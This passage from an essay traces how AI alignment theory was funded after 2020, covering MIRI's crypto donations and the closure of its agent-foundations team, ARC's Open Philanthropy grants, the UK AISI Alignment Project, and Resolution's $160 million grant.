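MIRI continued to publish some theory, but warned that it was unrepresentative of the rest of its work. For example, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agents without deciding in advance where the agent stops and the world begins. In the usual model, an agent receives observations through a fixed channel and sends actions back. But two people carrying a sofa upstairs can count as one agent dealing with the stairs, or as one person dealing with the stairs and a partner. Garrabrant's framework treats these as two ways of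 dividing up the same situation.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is about how to reason when the true state of the world is not among the possibilities being considered. Ordinary probability theory has trouble here because it only shifts belief among those possibilities. Both projects are agent foundations research in much the same sense as the papers from 2016. A reviewer who doubted that those papers would apply to deep learning would probably have doubted these projects too.

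### Two gifts of cryptocurrency

At the end of 2020 MIRI still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI reported receiving that year. That changed within months, when an anonymous investor gave MIRI tokens of the cryptocurrency MKR, which it sold for $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

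The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Even with that restriction, the two gifts could have replaced Open Philanthropy's money. MIRI spent about $5.4 million in 2022, the year Open Philanthropy's last grant ran out. The anonymous gift could have covered $2.5 million of this. Buterin's gift, if MIRI had not already spent it, could have covered the other $2.9 million and left about $1.5 million.

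### Did MIRI ask Open Philanthropy for more?

Neither organisation appears to have said publicly that MIRI applied for another grant or that Open Philanthropy turned it down. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it hadn't needed to raise additional funds "in some time", but this is only its own account, and a charity might say the same after a refusal. A critic of Open Philanthropy has claimed on a public forum that MIRI could not get funding from it, but this is an outsider's opinion and doesn't establish that MIRI ever applied.

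MIRI probably did not ask Open Philanthropy for another grant. In December 2020 it told supporters that it would wait until its plans were more solid before making its case to donors, and it then spent two years looking for a plan. When the last grant's term ended in early 2022, MIRI had no new research programme to propose and had recently received $20 million from other donors.

MIRI's later posts fit this reading. MIRI (2025) wrote that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support its work on policy and communication, and it had written much the same a year earlier. It would probably have known this if it had been asking them for money all along.

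MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and MIRI estimates that 62% of it came from returning donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, bringing the total to $3.4 million, a little over half of the $6 million goal. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz was one of the people behind Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to MIRI, and he was willing to support its new work as well.

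### The end of the agent-foundations team

In early 2024, MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research and expand its research team, although it expected to put policy and communication first. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding in time. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AI reached roughly human-level general ability. By then MIRI had worked on agent foundations for about ten years, and it judged that neither it nor anyone else had made much progress relative to what was needed.

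Someone at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the same plan. They thought research was what MIRI did best over the medium and long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. This would have given the theorists a role in the new strategy.

MIRI parted ways with the team at the end of June. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored it, but as AI improved they came to doubt that this kind of work would give significant results soon enough. MIRI considered changing the team's focus, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money and used MIRI only as its legal home, an arrangement AI Impacts already had. It decided against both (MIRI, 2024).

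The second option would have cost MIRI little, since other donors would have paid for the research. A commenter under the June newsletter asked why MIRI, which wanted to halt AI development, would not sponsor the research that a halt was supposed to allow time for. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research and expected to sponsor more, so the decision was a judgement about agent foundations in particular.

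Good Ventures announced in the same month that it would leave several smaller areas of giving. The two events were probably unconnected, since Open Philanthropy's money for MIRI had run out two years earlier. One participant in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* listed the areas as wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing and digital minds (the possible moral status of AI systems). All the exits together made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking. Moskovitz wrote in the same discussion that AI safety deserved more of his and his wife's limited attention for the time being.

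### Where the theorists looked for money

Abram Demski had been out of work for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He said the decision about the team had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and job and grant applications had taken up more. He had not secured any funding. He set up a page on Patreon, a website where supporters pay monthly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income. One reader soon signed up for the most expensive option, $500 a month, and others urged him to add a higher one.

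Demski planned to continue with agent foundations, especially a problem called tiling. Tiling is the question of when an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe, through each new version. He told a commenter that the successor doesn't have to be a copy, since almost everything else about it could change. The hard part is trusting a successor more intelligent than its designer. Nobody can predict such a system in detail, so the trust has to rest on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. People face the same question when they decide whether to trust an AI system. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the MIRI paper that did best in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, was about one version of this problem.

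He also wanted to work more openly. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that secret research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out because it was hard to see how it could do any good. He never knew what was supposed to happen if the researchers found something good enough. He also thought secrecy slowed the work because researchers got less feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

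Other former members of the team had similar trouble. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several of them but got relatively small amounts, according to a commenter involved in the effort. The researchers were still applying for money separately. Some supporters had hoped for a new institute with its own budget, which might also have attracted donors who disliked MIRI's political views.

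Individual researchers were a poor fit for Open Philanthropy, whatever its staff thought of their ideas. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, so people who needed less had to look elsewhere. The LTFF was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress this gap. ARC's first grant was below that range, at $265,000, so there were exceptions. But by the summer of 2024, MIRI no longer had an agent-foundations group that could have received Open Philanthropy's usual kind of grant.

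The Eisenstat Research Program was due to receive some money in 2026 from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. The program is probably the work of Sam Eisenstat, another theorist from the old MIRI team.

### ARC after its 2022 grants

ARC's staff have said little publicly about how they have funded their work since 2022. The most direct statement about a further grant comes from Open Philanthropy's side. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there on AI governance and policy and posts online as lukeprog, tried to correct misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy funded in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a discussion he started on 14 November 2024.

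Later in the discussion, Muehlhauser shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, which included the ARC researcher Eric Neyman. A commenter who had thought Open Philanthropy did not fund ARC asked whether Neyman belonged on the list. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and "would do so again", depending on considerations such as how much more money ARC could use.

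He was describing a former grantee in good standing. The second ARC grant ran out the month the discussion began, so his answer is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy had turned against ARC's theoretical work. It isn't very strong evidence, since he worked on governance and may not have known whether ARC had asked the technical team for a renewal.

The commenter replied that ARC had for a time avoided taking Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. If this is true, the personal ties between the two organisations cost ARC money. The commenter had been wrong about the 2022 grants moments earlier, and ARC does not seem to have confirmed the claim. But it would explain fairly well why there was no renewal, since Ajeya Cotra was in charge of the technical grants by then and ARC had other income.

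When Paul Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he wrote that he felt the safety community was undervaluing this type of work. He seems to have been thinking about people at least as much as money, since he ended by encouraging readers to apply for jobs at ARC and did not ask for donations. However, one of the vacancies was for a chief of staff who would help with funding.

Christiano argued that most alignment research could fail all at once. Some researchers try to influence what models learn in training, others to block harmful behaviour, and others to detect misalignment. He valued all of this work, but thought that people might at some point be unable to recognise harmful behaviour even when somebody pointed it out to them. Detecting a problem would not help much either if nobody knew how to fix it. Existing methods would then only delay the problem, probably by months or years,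 and everyone would be busy with emergencies during that time. He wanted some of the thinking about new methods done before then.

This is a modest claim, because Christiano also wrote that the large majority of alignment work should go towards scientific understanding of AI systems, and that fundamentally new methods deserved only "a bit of effort". A funder could agree with him and still spend only a small share of its budget on theory like ARC's. Christiano runs ARC, so he has an obvious interest in that share being larger.

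### Other openings for theorists

In February 2025, three months after ARC's second grant ended, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Most of the 21 research areas it listed were experimental, but two were close to ARC's interests. One was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. The other was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training towards one solution when several fit the data equally well. The two reporters in ARC's report on ELK are an example of such competing solutions.

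Open Philanthropy's call for proposals did not list agent foundations as an area, but it asked for new long-shot approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, so an agent foundations researcher like Demski could have applied under that heading. The call shows that Open Philanthropy was still interested in problems like ARC's after it had stopped publishing grants to ARC, but not how much of the money went to theorists.

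Governments and companies have since started funding alignment theory too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners that later included OpenAI and Microsoft. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications for its first round and chose 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. The total available is £27 million, so those 60 projects can receive at most £450,000 each on average. The institute did not name Coefficient Giving among the partners.

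Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their project began in theory, but they plan to try the method on models of a meaningful size. The Alignment Project started a year too late to help the theorists who left MIRI in the summer of 2024.

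### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's largest known commitment to alignment theory is a $160 million grant to Resolution, far more than anything it gave ARC or MIRI. Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced the grant in July 2026. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, not on research results.

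The unconditional part alone is about 70 times ARC's two grants combined, and about seven times Open Philanthropy's total general support for MIRI. These ratios do not measure how much the funder likes each group's ideas, because Resolution wants to hire quickly, pay well above normal nonprofit salaries and use a lot of computing power. Within a couple of months it had merged with Timaeus, another research group, and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. ARC had five full-time researchers at about that time. Much of Resolution's money will pay for experiments, and the group has not published how much is for theory.

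Resolution aims either to find ways of aligning AI that justify more confidence than today's methods, or to find out why this is hard. It argues that a large organisation makes sense now because AI systems can make real progress on theoretical problems. A group can therefore advance theory by buying computing time, which it could not do when MIRI and ARC started. Resolution also argues that theory suits automation because there are more ways to check whether an answer is right. A proof is either valid or not, while a researcher trying to raise a score on an experimental test may succeed without solving the problem.

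These are the grantee's reasons, and Coefficient Giving may have had others. It confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had consulted a dozen reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000. The staff may have known Irving's earlier research well enough to need less time, and they may also have thought the work was urgent. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years.

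### Short deadlines and automated theory

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought there was too little time for it. Resolution argues that the shortage of time is a reason to spend more on theory, because AI systems can now do some of the work. ARC's researchers also use AI extensively, and Christiano wants to hire someone to automate as much of their research as possible. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

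The prospect of AI helping with research could also have been an argument for keeping MIRI's agent-foundations team. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had drafted an open letter against the team's closure, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a period in which AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that it would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work, and never published the letter.

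But producing theorems faster would not have addressed the doubts some advisors had in 2016 about whether MIRI's results would matter for deep learning. Resolution's answer to this concern is to have theorists and experimenters work closely together, with enough computing power for small and medium-sized experiments. Agent foundations research is harder to test with such experiments.

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can trust a new model to train the next one. ARC would try to estimate from the new model's weights how often that model would misbehave. Demski is looking for conditions under which any agent would pass on its safety properties to a successor. If he finds them, someone will still have to show that the company's model meets them.
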